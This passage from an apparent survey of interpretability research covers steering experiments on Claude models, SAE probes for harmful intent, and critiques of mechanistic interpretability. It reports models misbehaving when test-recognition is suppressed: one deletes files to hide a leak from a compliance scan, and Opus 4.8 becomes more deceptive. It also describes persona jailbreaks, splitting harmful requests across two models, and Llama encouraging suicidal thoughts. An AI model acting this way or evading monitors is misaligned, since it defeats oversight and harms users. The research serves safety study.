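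Anthropic's researchers tried to separate the two by suppressing the model's recognition of tests. They made four directions from pairs of short prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as "an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user", and the second as "an AI having a conversation with a user". As Turner and colleagues had done with "Love" and "Hate", they subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's, using the last token of each. They then steered the model away from the resulting direction at every token of the scenarios.

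They also tried ten SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of these had become more active on misalignment tests as training went on. Weak steering did nothing and strong steering made the model incoherent, so the researchers used trial and error to find the strength that gave the largest visible effect without seriously degrading the output. They left garbled responses out of the analysis.

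Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also raised misbehaviour above zero. The highest rates were 8 to 9 per cent, and most of the other directions gave 1 to 5 per cent or none. In one scenario, the model worked for a company and had shared the company's proprietary techniques with students. A compliance scan was about to reveal this, and a maintenance window let the model delete the files without leaving a record. Normally it refused outright. With the testing direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

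Any large disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ten SAE features chosen at random, using pushes of the same size. These pushes reduced talk of testing by a smaller amount, and the model never misbehaved. This is good evidence that the content of the original directions mattered. Some of those directions may still have mixed recognition of tests with something else, such as a disposition to act ethically. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since neither the prompts nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct.

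The researchers also checked whether the features affect the model's behavior without steering. They took 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned being tested. In the remaining responses, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted misalignment only a little better than chance. Recognizing tests therefore seems to explain a small part of why the model behaves well in one scenario and badly in another.

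### Why 8 per cent is not a rate for real use

The 8 per cent figure is the highest of 14 results on a single set of prompts, so it rests on eight or nine responses, and the researchers had chosen the steering strength to make effects visible. The experiment therefore doesn't support presenting 8 per cent as the model's true rate of misalignment, which the test had hidden, as people who retell this story often do. The results on other tests were weaker. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to one or a few cases, while Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in more than 40 per cent. In a test involving financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero.

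Steering also makes the tested model different from the one people use. In the scenario with the students, the model deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually accompanies such a decision. Anthropic suggests that steering may have led it to take whatever actions were available without considering whether they were right, or may have impaired its reasoning. The scenarios are also still contrived, even if the model no longer recognises this, so a rate measured on them would not carry over to ordinary requests.

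The experiment shows that Sonnet 4.5's perfect score depended partly on the model recognising the test. It doesn't show that the model was behaving well to deceive its testers, because noticing a test might just remind a model of its ethical principles. A version from earlier in training reacted more strongly to suppression and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. The final version never misbehaved more than Sonnet 4, so Anthropic concludes that its behaviour had also improved for reasons unrelated to recognising tests.

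In Nanda's account, subtracting the activations of one prompt from those of another was enough for the steering, and the long effort to reverse-engineer networks contributed nothing. But in Anthropic's results SAE features worked too, and researchers had noticed the model's growing attention to suspicious content by comparing such features over the course of training. Anthropic also repeated the steering in automated audits, in which another AI model sets up situations and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of misconduct, one from an SAE and one from a pair of prompts. Still, an SAE takes a great deal of computation to train and a pair of prompts takes almost none, so if SAEs do no better, that counts against using them to suppress a concept that researchers can already describe.

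### The same test on later models

Anthropic has kept using the method in its pre-release checks. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, it steered only with directions made from prompts. The controls were now directions made from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. Suppressing one of the four test-related directions, the contrast between testing and conversation, moderately increased misbehaviour in the audits. Most of the increase came from the model cooperating more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the people deploying it. Suppressing the other three had much smaller effects. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

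Anthropic's researchers also tested whether suppression removed the model's awareness. They used an activation oracle, a model that interprets another model's activations in words, much as a natural language autoencoder does. In the blackmail scenario, steering almost eliminated Opus 4.6's statements that it was in a test, but the oracle's descriptions still showed signs of awareness fairly often. A steered model may therefore behave better than it would if it were truly unaware. The test could also overstate how often the model would misbehave. Anthropic points out that asking whether a request is a test could be part of how the model recognises misuse, and it might ask the same question in real use. If so, suppressing that question disables a working safeguard.

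The April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview were similar. Anthropic suppressed three new directions, one each for recognising tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. Suppressing each one moderately increased misbehaviour in an early version of the model, again mainly cooperation with misuse. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

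The control results were less reassuring for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that suppressing any of three evaluation-related directions reduced the model's talk of testing and increased its misbehaviour. But steering with unrelated control directions changed both measures in the same way, though usually by less, and one control reduced talk of testing about as much as the evaluation-related directions did. Steering with any of the directions tried also measurably lowered the quality of the model's output. Some of the extra misbehaviour may therefore have come from the general disruption of steering rather than from suppressing evaluation-related directions in particular.

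The kind of misbehaviour also changed. Opus 4.8 became more deceptive and omitted important information more often. In the scenarios with the largest increases, the model often identified a problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway or didn't mention the problem in its final response. Anthropic tentatively concludes from this that evaluation awareness makes the model somewhat more honest and thorough. Damage to the link between reasoning and response could produce the same pattern, and the control results make that explanation harder to dismiss than it was for Sonnet 4.5.

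### Why Google DeepMind gave up most of its SAE research

Nanda's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. Nanda later said he learned little in the first half of that year because nobody knew what a better score would let them do. The team then looked for a practical task where SAEs should have an advantage.

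Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested ways to detect harmful intent in users' requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models, and reported the results in 2025. Such a detector has to cope with new attempts to disguise harmful requests. The researchers expected an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation, to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE features, each standing for a recognisable concept, to pick up fewer of these patterns and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

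They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some examples contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as putting the text into capital letters, so a probe could not succeed by spotting alarming words. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

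The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, where the researchers had expected it to do better. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the gap arose because the SAEs lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar requests with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the improved ones.

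SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the training data. The researchers inspected the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests and found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected this before making the comparison, which helped the linear probe too, so the results somewhat understate what SAEs contributed. But this advantage may not be unique to SAEs, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found accidental patterns of this sort equally well with simple methods.

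The team changed its plans because of more than one disappointing task. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared probes on a wide range of datasets, and SAE probes did best only rarely, mainly when many labels were wrong or possibly when there was little data. Their project's *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising SAE results repeatedly vanished once the researchers had worked hard enough on a rival method. Other groups had reported that SAEs did poorly at removing knowledge from models and, in the AxBench comparison, at steering them. Anthropic had found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, but Smith and colleagues thought that a better kind of ordinary probe might match them.

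These results leave open why SAEs fall short. Harmful intent may not break down into a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would give a poor detector. Or the SAEs may have failed to learn the right concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) supports the second explanation with artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions explained about 71 per cent of the variance. An SAE could therefore score fairly well on explained variance, the measure the field had spent years improving, while missing most of the true features.

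Smith and colleagues cut back their work on improving SAEs but kept using them as a tool. Nanda's rule of thumb is that SAEs are good for coming up with ideas when nobody knows what is happening inside a model. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, linear probes and simple steering vectors work better.

### Objections to judging by results

Some safety researchers think this strategy gives up too much. They argue that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity and that nobody can predict what a breakthrough will be useful for. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world before working it out, and he would have been even less likely to if he had considered only plans expected to produce results within ten years. A field that rewards small, measurable gains may end up with researchers who never try to understand intelligence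 well enough to solve AI misalignment.

Defenders of the pragmatic approach answer that most progress comes in small steps, and that enough of these steps could greatly reduce the risk. Nanda's team agrees that undirected research may produce the most important insights and wants part of the field to pursue it. But it thinks interpretability researchers are already drawn to such work, so one more researcher would usually do more good on a practical problem. It also accepts work driven by curiosity, provided researchers stop after a set period, ideally two weeks, and look for a task that could confirm their findings. The Anthropic team behind the Sonnet 4.5 experiment works more freely, exploring until it has an explanation and using objective tasks mostly as a final check.

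Adding safeguards based on partial knowledge helps if they fail independently, because each new one catches some of what the others miss. But if a very capable model could get past all of them for the same reason, adding more would help little, and only a deeper theory might reveal the common weakness. The disappointing record of SAEs doesn't settle this, since it concerns only one method. The simple methods also draw on basic research, since they rely on the idea that networks represent concepts as directions.

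Critics also point out that a method can improve a safety metric without teaching anyone how the model works, and that a real discovery about a mechanism may be no more useful in practice than a well-written prompt. Research on internals is expensive, yet under the pragmatic approach it has to compete with cheap methods that ignore them. Critics expect the projects that survive to be the ones that improve a metric, whether or not anyone understands why. They see natural language autoencoders, which are black boxes themselves, as an early example.

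Nanda's team partly accepts the charge. It says the Sonnet 4.5 experiment uses internals for control rather than understanding, and sees nothing wrong with that if the method works. It adds that proxy tasks can reward understanding when success depends on explaining a model or correctly predicting its behaviour. Comparisons with simple methods also help keep researchers from believing they understand more than they do. The SAE researchers' promising results disappeared when they made such comparisons.

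The criticism is stronger when no one can tell whether a method has worked without knowing its mechanism. Anthropic could measure that Opus 4.8 behaved worse under steering, but could not say how much of the change came from reduced awareness and how much from damage. Random controls rule out some explanations but do not identify the right one. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it did not understand what caused the effect and suggested tracing circuits to find out. Another option is to practise on models whose behaviour is already known. The researcher Tim Hua has checked steering against models deliberately trained to act differently in evaluations.

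## The case that internal structure is the wrong place to intervene

Nanda's team gave up on explaining whole networks but still works with their internals. Other critics would put far less effort into interpretability, for different reasons that people often conflate. Some think a large network has no explanation short enough for a person to use. Others expect easier methods to do the same job, or doubt that control over one mechanism would last. One of the best-known critics supports changing activations, so he objects to a kind of explanation, not to internal intervention.

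### Complexity and compression

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) make the broadest objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Hendrycks and Hiscott use "mechanistic interpretability" to mean the search for specific neurons and circuits responsible for a task, a narrower sense than many researchers use.

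Critics of intervening on internal structure see language models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections produce behaviour that no part has by itself. Scientists rarely study such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain what someone did by adding up the contributions of neurons. People can't fully explain their own choices either. A driver who picks one parking space over the next may be unable to say why.

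Hendrycks and Hiscott's second point is that an explanation short enough to understand would probably leave out some of what the model does. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a paragraph that someone can hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If so short a summary captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved "ages ago". A summary can keep the main patterns and drop the rare cases, but systems often become dangerous in those rare cases.

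This is a good argument against an explanation that is both short and complete. It is weaker against a long explanation that researchers search with software, as Anthropic's researchers did when they had another AI system label millions of features. Changing a single behaviour also requires much less than a complete explanation. GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion weights, but the vector that made it talk about weddings had only 1,600 numbers for each token position it covered.

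In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford interpretability researcher Christopher Potts (2025) responds to the complexity argument. He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on understanding. This comparison supports trying to understand networks, but it gives less support to anyone who wants guarantees about their behavior, since biologists seldom have to certify that an organism will never do something.

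Dmitry Vaintrob, in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, gives a reason why the small-scale details of a network might not matter. An engineer can check that a bridge is stable without knowing the crystal structure of its steel, because small-scale variations affect the whole only through a few large-scale quantities such as strain and heat. Networks may have a similar separation of scales. If deception is a large-scale behaviour, and only a handful of such behaviours are active at each token, a monitor could check those and ignore the smaller-scale details. Vaintrob considers this story plausible but doesn't put its probability above 50 per cent. Accepting it would also mean conceding a good deal to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who want researchers to start from the large scale.

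### A record of short-lived results

The other half of the essay covers what the field has delivered. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's decision. Researchers reported in 2020 that the maps barely changed when they set layers of the model to random values, so the maps could hardly have shown what the model had learned. In 2021 another group collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, and saw a clear pattern that vanished when they switched to a different dataset. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task. The components they identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

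Hendrycks and Hiscott add the disappointing results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". The newsletter edition of their essay overstates one part of the evidence by reporting that Google DeepMind is deprioritising its work on mechanistic interpretability. The magazine version correctly limits this to SAEs. Some of the failures may also be temporary. If Cammarata is right about InceptionV1, neurons that respond to several unrelated things may result from weak tools and poor architecture.

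Results since May 2025 also show that "nonexistent" is too strong. Reading Claude Opus 4.6's activations led Anthropic to the faulty training data behind the model's replies in Russian, and steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that its perfect safety score depended partly on recognising the test. But the tool used for the first result is itself a black box, and the steering needed only a few contrasting prompts. Neither result required a map of circuits, so both are consistent with the view that bottom-up explanation has produced little of practical use.

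### Representation engineering

Hendrycks instead prefers representation engineering, a method he, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Its basic units are patterns of activity across many neurons, and it doesn't try to explain the parts. A researcher starts with a high-level concept such as honesty, finds a direction that separates the model's activations on honest and dishonest answers, and uses that direction either to read how honest the model's current state is or to steer the model towards honesty.

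Someone tracing a circuit would also ask which attention heads write this direction and how later layers use it, but representation engineering doesn't require answers to those questions. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the approach has made models more honest and more robust to adversarial attacks, and has removed knowledge of dual-use subjects, which can be used to protect or to harm. They also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and infer that a model's overall organisation matters more than any single component.

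Turner and colleagues used these operations for steering, and Arditi and colleagues used them on refusal. Hendrycks therefore rejects bottom-up explanation but accepts intervention on internals, and people who cite his essay against every kind of internal control have misread it. Part of the dispute is about how to define mechanistic interpretability. If the term covers representations as well as circuits, representation engineering is a branch of it.

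The objection about rare cases applies to his own method too. A direction estimated from a set of prompts greatly simplifies whatever the model does when it is honest, and it may fail on the same unusual inputs that the objection is about. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't address this. Their best defence is that developers can test an intervention on rare cases without explaining how it works, but that would defend a circuit-based intervention equally well.

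### Other ways to the same goals

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, made a different argument in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Nanda had listed 20 ways interpretability might make AI safer, and Segerie answered almost all of them. Overall, he claimed that whatever people hope to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

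One of Nanda's routes was to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones. Segerie replied that features are not dangerous by themselves, any more than single atoms are. A feature that responds to guns may show only that the model can recognise a gun. The worrying properties are broad abilities such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). Situational awareness probably draws on features for the date, the location and what the user needs, and removing those would make a model much less useful.

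Scanning for deception was the main motive for the field. Segerie challenged it with an argument borrowed from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A model that has never had a chance to seize power need not have a plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle, but it might still take the chance if one came. This is a serious difficulty for Amodei's scanner, because even a perfect reading of the model's present thoughts would find no plan to seize power.

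Segerie also doubted that interpretability helps anyone predict what future models will do. The standard example of such help was induction heads, which appear at the point in training when a model suddenly learns to copy patterns. But researchers can detect that jump by measuring the model's errors and asking it to repeat random sequences, and the internal explanation came afterwards.

He did see promise in finding a model's goal and replacing it with a better one, because that wouldn't require reverse-engineering the whole network. He was less sure about steering vectors. He asked whether steering a deceptive model with the difference between its activations on a joyful prompt and a sad one would just produce a joyful deceptive model. The contrast between the prompts determines what the vector changes, and nobody has a pair of prompts that reliably isolates a deception they haven't yet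 found.

He preferred monitoring what models write. He expected that the first AI systems capable of a dangerous plan would need to work it out in text, which overseers could monitor more easily than activations. He wanted developers to keep that text in understandable English. He also thought that interpretability took too many people away from other work, including governance. On one 2023 training course for safety researchers, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability. One of the people who ran the course replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills, not to reflect research priorities.

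Segerie's argument rests on a comparison with other methods, so it weakens when those methods become less reliable. Models' written reasoning has become a less dependable guide to their thinking since 2023, which is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. In a comment on Segerie's post, Hubinger objected that Segerie had quoted him on how hard it is to detect deception from internals but had left out his view that the other methods are harder still. At least one comparison now also counts against the general claim. In Anthropic's auditing game, agents without the training data did better with natural language autoencoders than with other tools, although they still usually failed.

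In much of the post, Segerie is in effect saying that he cannot see how a technique would help. The researcher Richard Ngo thought this proves little, because nobody can see how until someone invents the technique. Segerie answered that such a defence would protect any research programme from criticism. He has since become more optimistic, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering, and accepts that some of his claims are now incorrect, but he still thinks the post was right about priorities.

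### An engineer's test

Stephen Casper began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) as a doctoral student at MIT. He saw a large gap between the amount of interpretability research and its use by engineers, and proposed judging tools by whether they help with real problems. This standard leaves open whether the tools will meet it. Casper works in the field himself, and he and Nanda both co-wrote the survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues.

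Casper thinks an interpretability tool should let people predict how a model will handle new inputs, guide edits that change what the model does, or replace the model with a simpler program that does the same work. For Casper, it isn't enough that an explanation looks right to the person who found it. The tool should also be compared with every other method on equal terms. Segerie gives an example of unequal treatment. In 2023, without interpreting any internals, researchers found attacks that worked on leading chat models. He thinks the safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability researchers had achieved the same thing by studying activations.

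In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Casper discussed a benchmark built on this principle. It measures whether interpretability tools help people find trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a network to cause a particular misbehaviour. Since the experimenters know which trojans were planted, they don't have to judge whether an explanation is plausible. But a trojan planted for a test may be easier to find than a tendency that arose by itself.

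Casper later added the requirement that a useful and competitive tool must also reduce risk more than it helps developers build stronger systems. In 2024 he considered the refusal direction and Golden Gate Claude impressive demonstrations under convenient conditions. He thought one project had only just become useful in the competitive sense. Its researchers had extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players.

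Some interpretability researchers never set out to meet Casper's test. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger said he wouldn't consider prediction and control the core idea of the field, which people often describe as basic science. That is a fair answer from someone who wants to understand networks for its own sake. A laboratory that justifies the research by its safety benefits can't give that answer as easily, because the test requires only evidence of those benefits.

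### When another mechanism takes over

*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* (MoSSAIC), a series of posts, raises a problem that would remain even if today's tools worked well. It argues that safety research on internals relies on two assumptions: that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for the tools to keep working as capabilities grow, and that facts about that structure support reliable conclusions about safety.

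A system's substrate here means whatever it runs on, which for a language model includes both the transformer architecture and the hardware. The same task can run on very different substrates. A cash register can add in base 10 or in binary, and learning to block addition in one machine would teach someone little about the other. Similarly, an experiment may show that removing mechanism M stops behaviour B on the inputs tested, but to guarantee that B never happens, researchers would also need to show that no other mechanism can produce it.

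The series gives an example from 1996, when the engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. Parts of the circuit had no connection to the path from input to output, but the circuit didn't work without them because it relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring components. An inspector following the wiring diagram would have dismissed those parts as irrelevant.

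With language models, the targeted mechanism can move to more places, including outside the model. Suppose researchers build probes that detect planning, and a company then connects the model to external memory and software tools. Part of the plan may end up in the memory, which the probes don't monitor. A plan can also be spread over several models. In a 2024 experiment that the series cites, Jones and colleagues got harmful code out of two models by dividing the work so that the better-protected model received only harmless-looking pieces. A new architecture can also cause problems, even when no one is trying to evade detection. Researchers had to rework existing tools to study Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, even though its computation turned out to be mathematically equivalent to a form of attention.

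Some of the evidence from steering fits this worry. The 11 kinds of refusal have distinct directions, and when Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 until it almost stopped mentioning tests, its activations still showed signs that it was aware of being tested. Models can also lose whole layers and behave much as before, which suggests that they contain spare routes. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite this resilience in favour of representation engineering, but spare routes could also let a model get around a suppressed direction.

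How much this matters depends on what is causing the model to change. A finished model's weights stay fixed, so a mechanism that researchers find in it will still be there later. If developers keep training the model while penalising one mechanism, they may select for another. MoSSAIC presents its more extreme scenarios, in which AI systems redesign themselves, as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are. Vaintrob agrees that a network could in principle hide deception so well that nobody could ever find it, but argues that the networks training can produce may be much easier to inspect.

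Behavioural tests have the same weakness. A company that has tested a model in isolation, with either kind of test, knows little about how the model will act with new tools. The MoSSAIC argument is therefore a reason to repeat every check when the system changes. It counts against internal methods in particular only where small changes in structure break them while behavioural tests still work.

### What one reliable use would change

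If a developer showed that an internal tool prevented some serious misbehaviour in a widely used model better than prompting or fine-tuning did, and that it kept working through several new versions, Segerie's general claim would have a clear counterexample, though his objections to the other routes could still be right. The result would also refute the complaint that interpretability has no practical returns, unless the tool was a simple direction, which Hendrycks could count as a success for his own approach.

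Such a result would meet Casper's standard and strengthen the case for it. It would hardly affect the compression argument, because a tool can work without anyone being able to explain the whole model. It would also hardly affect MoSSAIC's demand for proof that no other mechanism can take over, though that worry would become less pressing with each new architecture on which the tool worked. No result so far clearly fits this description. Anthropic's suppression tests are part of its pre-release checks, but they diagnose models and don't control the versions people use.

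Potts thinks critics overlook interpretability's successes outside safety. He credits it with better image classifiers as early as 2013, and says the discovery of induction heads led to improved alternatives to the transformer. Segerie cites the same discovery as evidence of harm, since it helped developers build more capable systems. Potts's list is longer and easier to defend because he also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability, and a critic of circuit-tracing could accept most of his examples.

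Potts largely agrees with the sceptics on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and the company fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. As far as the public knows, neither the discovery nor the fix involved analysing the model's circuits or activations. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

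In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda doubts that either interpretability or behavioural testing will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, by which he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He used to believe the common argument that only interpretability can be trusted to catch a deceptive AI, because such an AI can fake its words more easily than its thoughts. He now thinks this argument counts only the flaws in behavioural tests and leaves out equally deep flaws in interpretability, such as superposition and the errors in every current tool.

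Nanda would therefore combine internal methods with others. Overseers can ask many copies of a model the same question and look for inconsistencies, or edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it isn't being tested. Internal methods add a signal that may fail for different reasons. If two detectors each miss a fifth of deceptive actions, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in 25. Nanda still doesn't put interpretability first, because he thinks monitoring written reasoning is probably easier. But he told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he finds simple, boring and effective.

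A reader of Nanda's essay gave a reason to expect that working with internals is worth the effort. Companies train models heavily to sound like friendly assistants, which may teach them to give reassuring answers regardless of what is happening inside them. This training has shaped activations less directly, so they may be a more reliable guide to the model than its answers, at least until developers start training on them too.

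## What has been changed beyond refusal

Refusal is easy to recognise in a model's output, and developers deliberately train it into chat models. Many other behaviours people want to control are vaguer or appear unintentionally. Zhang and colleagues divide the uses of internal intervention into eight areas, including social bias, skill in different languages and the cost of training. Truthfulness, the assistant's character, emotion concepts and mathematical reasoning make good test cases because researchers can explain why some of these interventions worked better than they can explain others.

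### Truthfulness

Language models sometimes repeat a popular misconception even when a probe on their activations can distinguish the true answer from the false one. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Kenneth Li and colleagues, was an early attempt to use that internal information to correct the output. The experiments used three open models, LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna.

The researchers began with questions and answers labelled as true or false. They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head and kept the heads whose probes did best. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted each chosen head's output x along a direction θ associated with true answers:

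x → x + aσθ

Here σ measures how much the head's output normally varies along θ, so a sets the size of the push relative to that variation. This is the basic form of steering, applied to selected heads instead of the whole residual stream.

On TruthfulQA, the intervention raised Alpaca's score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Strengthening the intervention made the answers more truthful but less helpful, since a model can avoid saying anything false by saying very little.

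TruthfulQA is a narrow test, because a model could do well on it by distrusting popular beliefs without becoming more honest about its own actions. Caution may also raise scores, since they fell when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering directions pick up accidental features of the examples used to make them and generalise unreliably. *Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the main limits in this literature. A direction learned from labelled answers may therefore represent something that usually accompanies truth in those examples rather than truth itself.

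### The assistant as one character among many

Before chat training, a language model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and tested how firmly training keeps the models in character.

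The researchers chose 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and hive. For each role they wrote five system prompts and asked the same 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They used another language model to identify the responses that played the role, then averaged the activations over those responses. Earlier work on persona vectors had found directions for single character traits in much the same way.

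Lu and colleagues compared the averages and found that the largest source of variation ran from bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other. In all three models, the default assistant was almost at the reviewer and consultant end. They then calculated the difference between the default assistant's mean activations and the mean activations recorded while the models played other roles. They called this direction, v, the Assistant Axis.

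Steering along this direction changed how fully the models took on a role. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. They also steered two models that had not yet had chat training. When pushed towards the assistant end, these models more often described their work as that of a therapist or consultant. This suggests that chat training builds the assistant partly out of helpful human characters already present in the model.

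Models also moved along the axis without being steered. Lu and colleagues had other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the assistant end, but conversations about emotional troubles or the model's own nature drew them away. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

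A model's position on the axis after one turn was moderately correlated with how often it answered harmful questions on the next turn, with coefficients between 0.39 and 0.52. But the axis measures distance from the usual character, and some unusual characters are harmless. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Capping an activation

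Adding a constant amount of v to every activation would counteract drift, but it would also shift activations that were already normal, which can degrade the model's output. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), steering Llama 3.1 8B away from toxic language at every token raised the perplexity of its answers to ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 48.6. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so higher values usually mean less natural writing.

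Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which pushes only when an activation leaves its normal range. For each token, the procedure measures h·v, the activation's position along the axis, with v scaled to unit length. It compares this value with a threshold τ. If the value is at or above τ, the activation stays as it is. If the value is below τ, the procedure adds just enough v to bring it up to τ. One formula covers both cases:

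h → h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 2. An activation at 3 gives min(1, 0), which is 0, so nothing changes. An activation at 0.5 gives min(−1.5, 0), which is −1.5, and subtracting −1.5v moves it up to 2. Adding a constant 1.5v would also bring the second activation to 2, but it would move the first from 3 to 4.5, possibly higher than the model ever goes by itself. It would also raise an activation at −1 only to 0.5. Despite its name, the cap works here as a floor, and unlike clamping, it leaves normal variation above that floor intact.

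To set τ, the researchers tried several percentiles of the positions on the axis of the responses they had used to map the roles. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. They report that this is close to the default assistant's average position. A good share of normal activations must fall somewhat below that average, so the cap probably raises those in ordinary use too. The cap was useful only when applied to several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80.

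The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without intervention, 65 to 89 per cent of these jailbreaks succeeded, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent in Qwen and Llama, with no loss of performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Capping also reduced the harm in the conversation with the distressed user.

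After a 60 per cent reduction from such high rates, roughly a quarter to a third of the attempts still succeed. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold by comparing scores on these same tests, so the cap might perform less well on new jailbreaks and tasks. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that, in Qwen, thresholds for normal activations calibrated in English do not transfer to other languages. If a language's ordinary activations lie below the English floor, the cap changes them all the time, and if they lie far above it, the cap may miss real drift.

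Character can also be changed permanently in the weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning two copies of a model on a small set of examples, one copy towards a behaviour and the other towards its opposite. Subtracting one set of weight changes from the other gives a direction in the space of weights, and researchers can add or remove a multiple of it:

w → w + k(Δ₁ − Δ₂)

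Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two sets of weight changes, and k sets the strength and sign. The method reduced sycophancy and often generalised further than steering activations did. It could also make a model misaligned.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The work on truthfulness and character all used open-weight models. In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic reported a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's commercial models. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises the main results. The model's activations represent broad emotion concepts that carry over from one kind of text to another. Similar emotions have similar representations, and the main differences among the representations correspond roughly to how pleasant and how intense the emotions are.

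The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. The directions for the current speaker overlap with those the researchers extracted from third-person stories, so the model seems to use much the same concepts when it writes about a frightened character as when it takes its own turn in a conversation.

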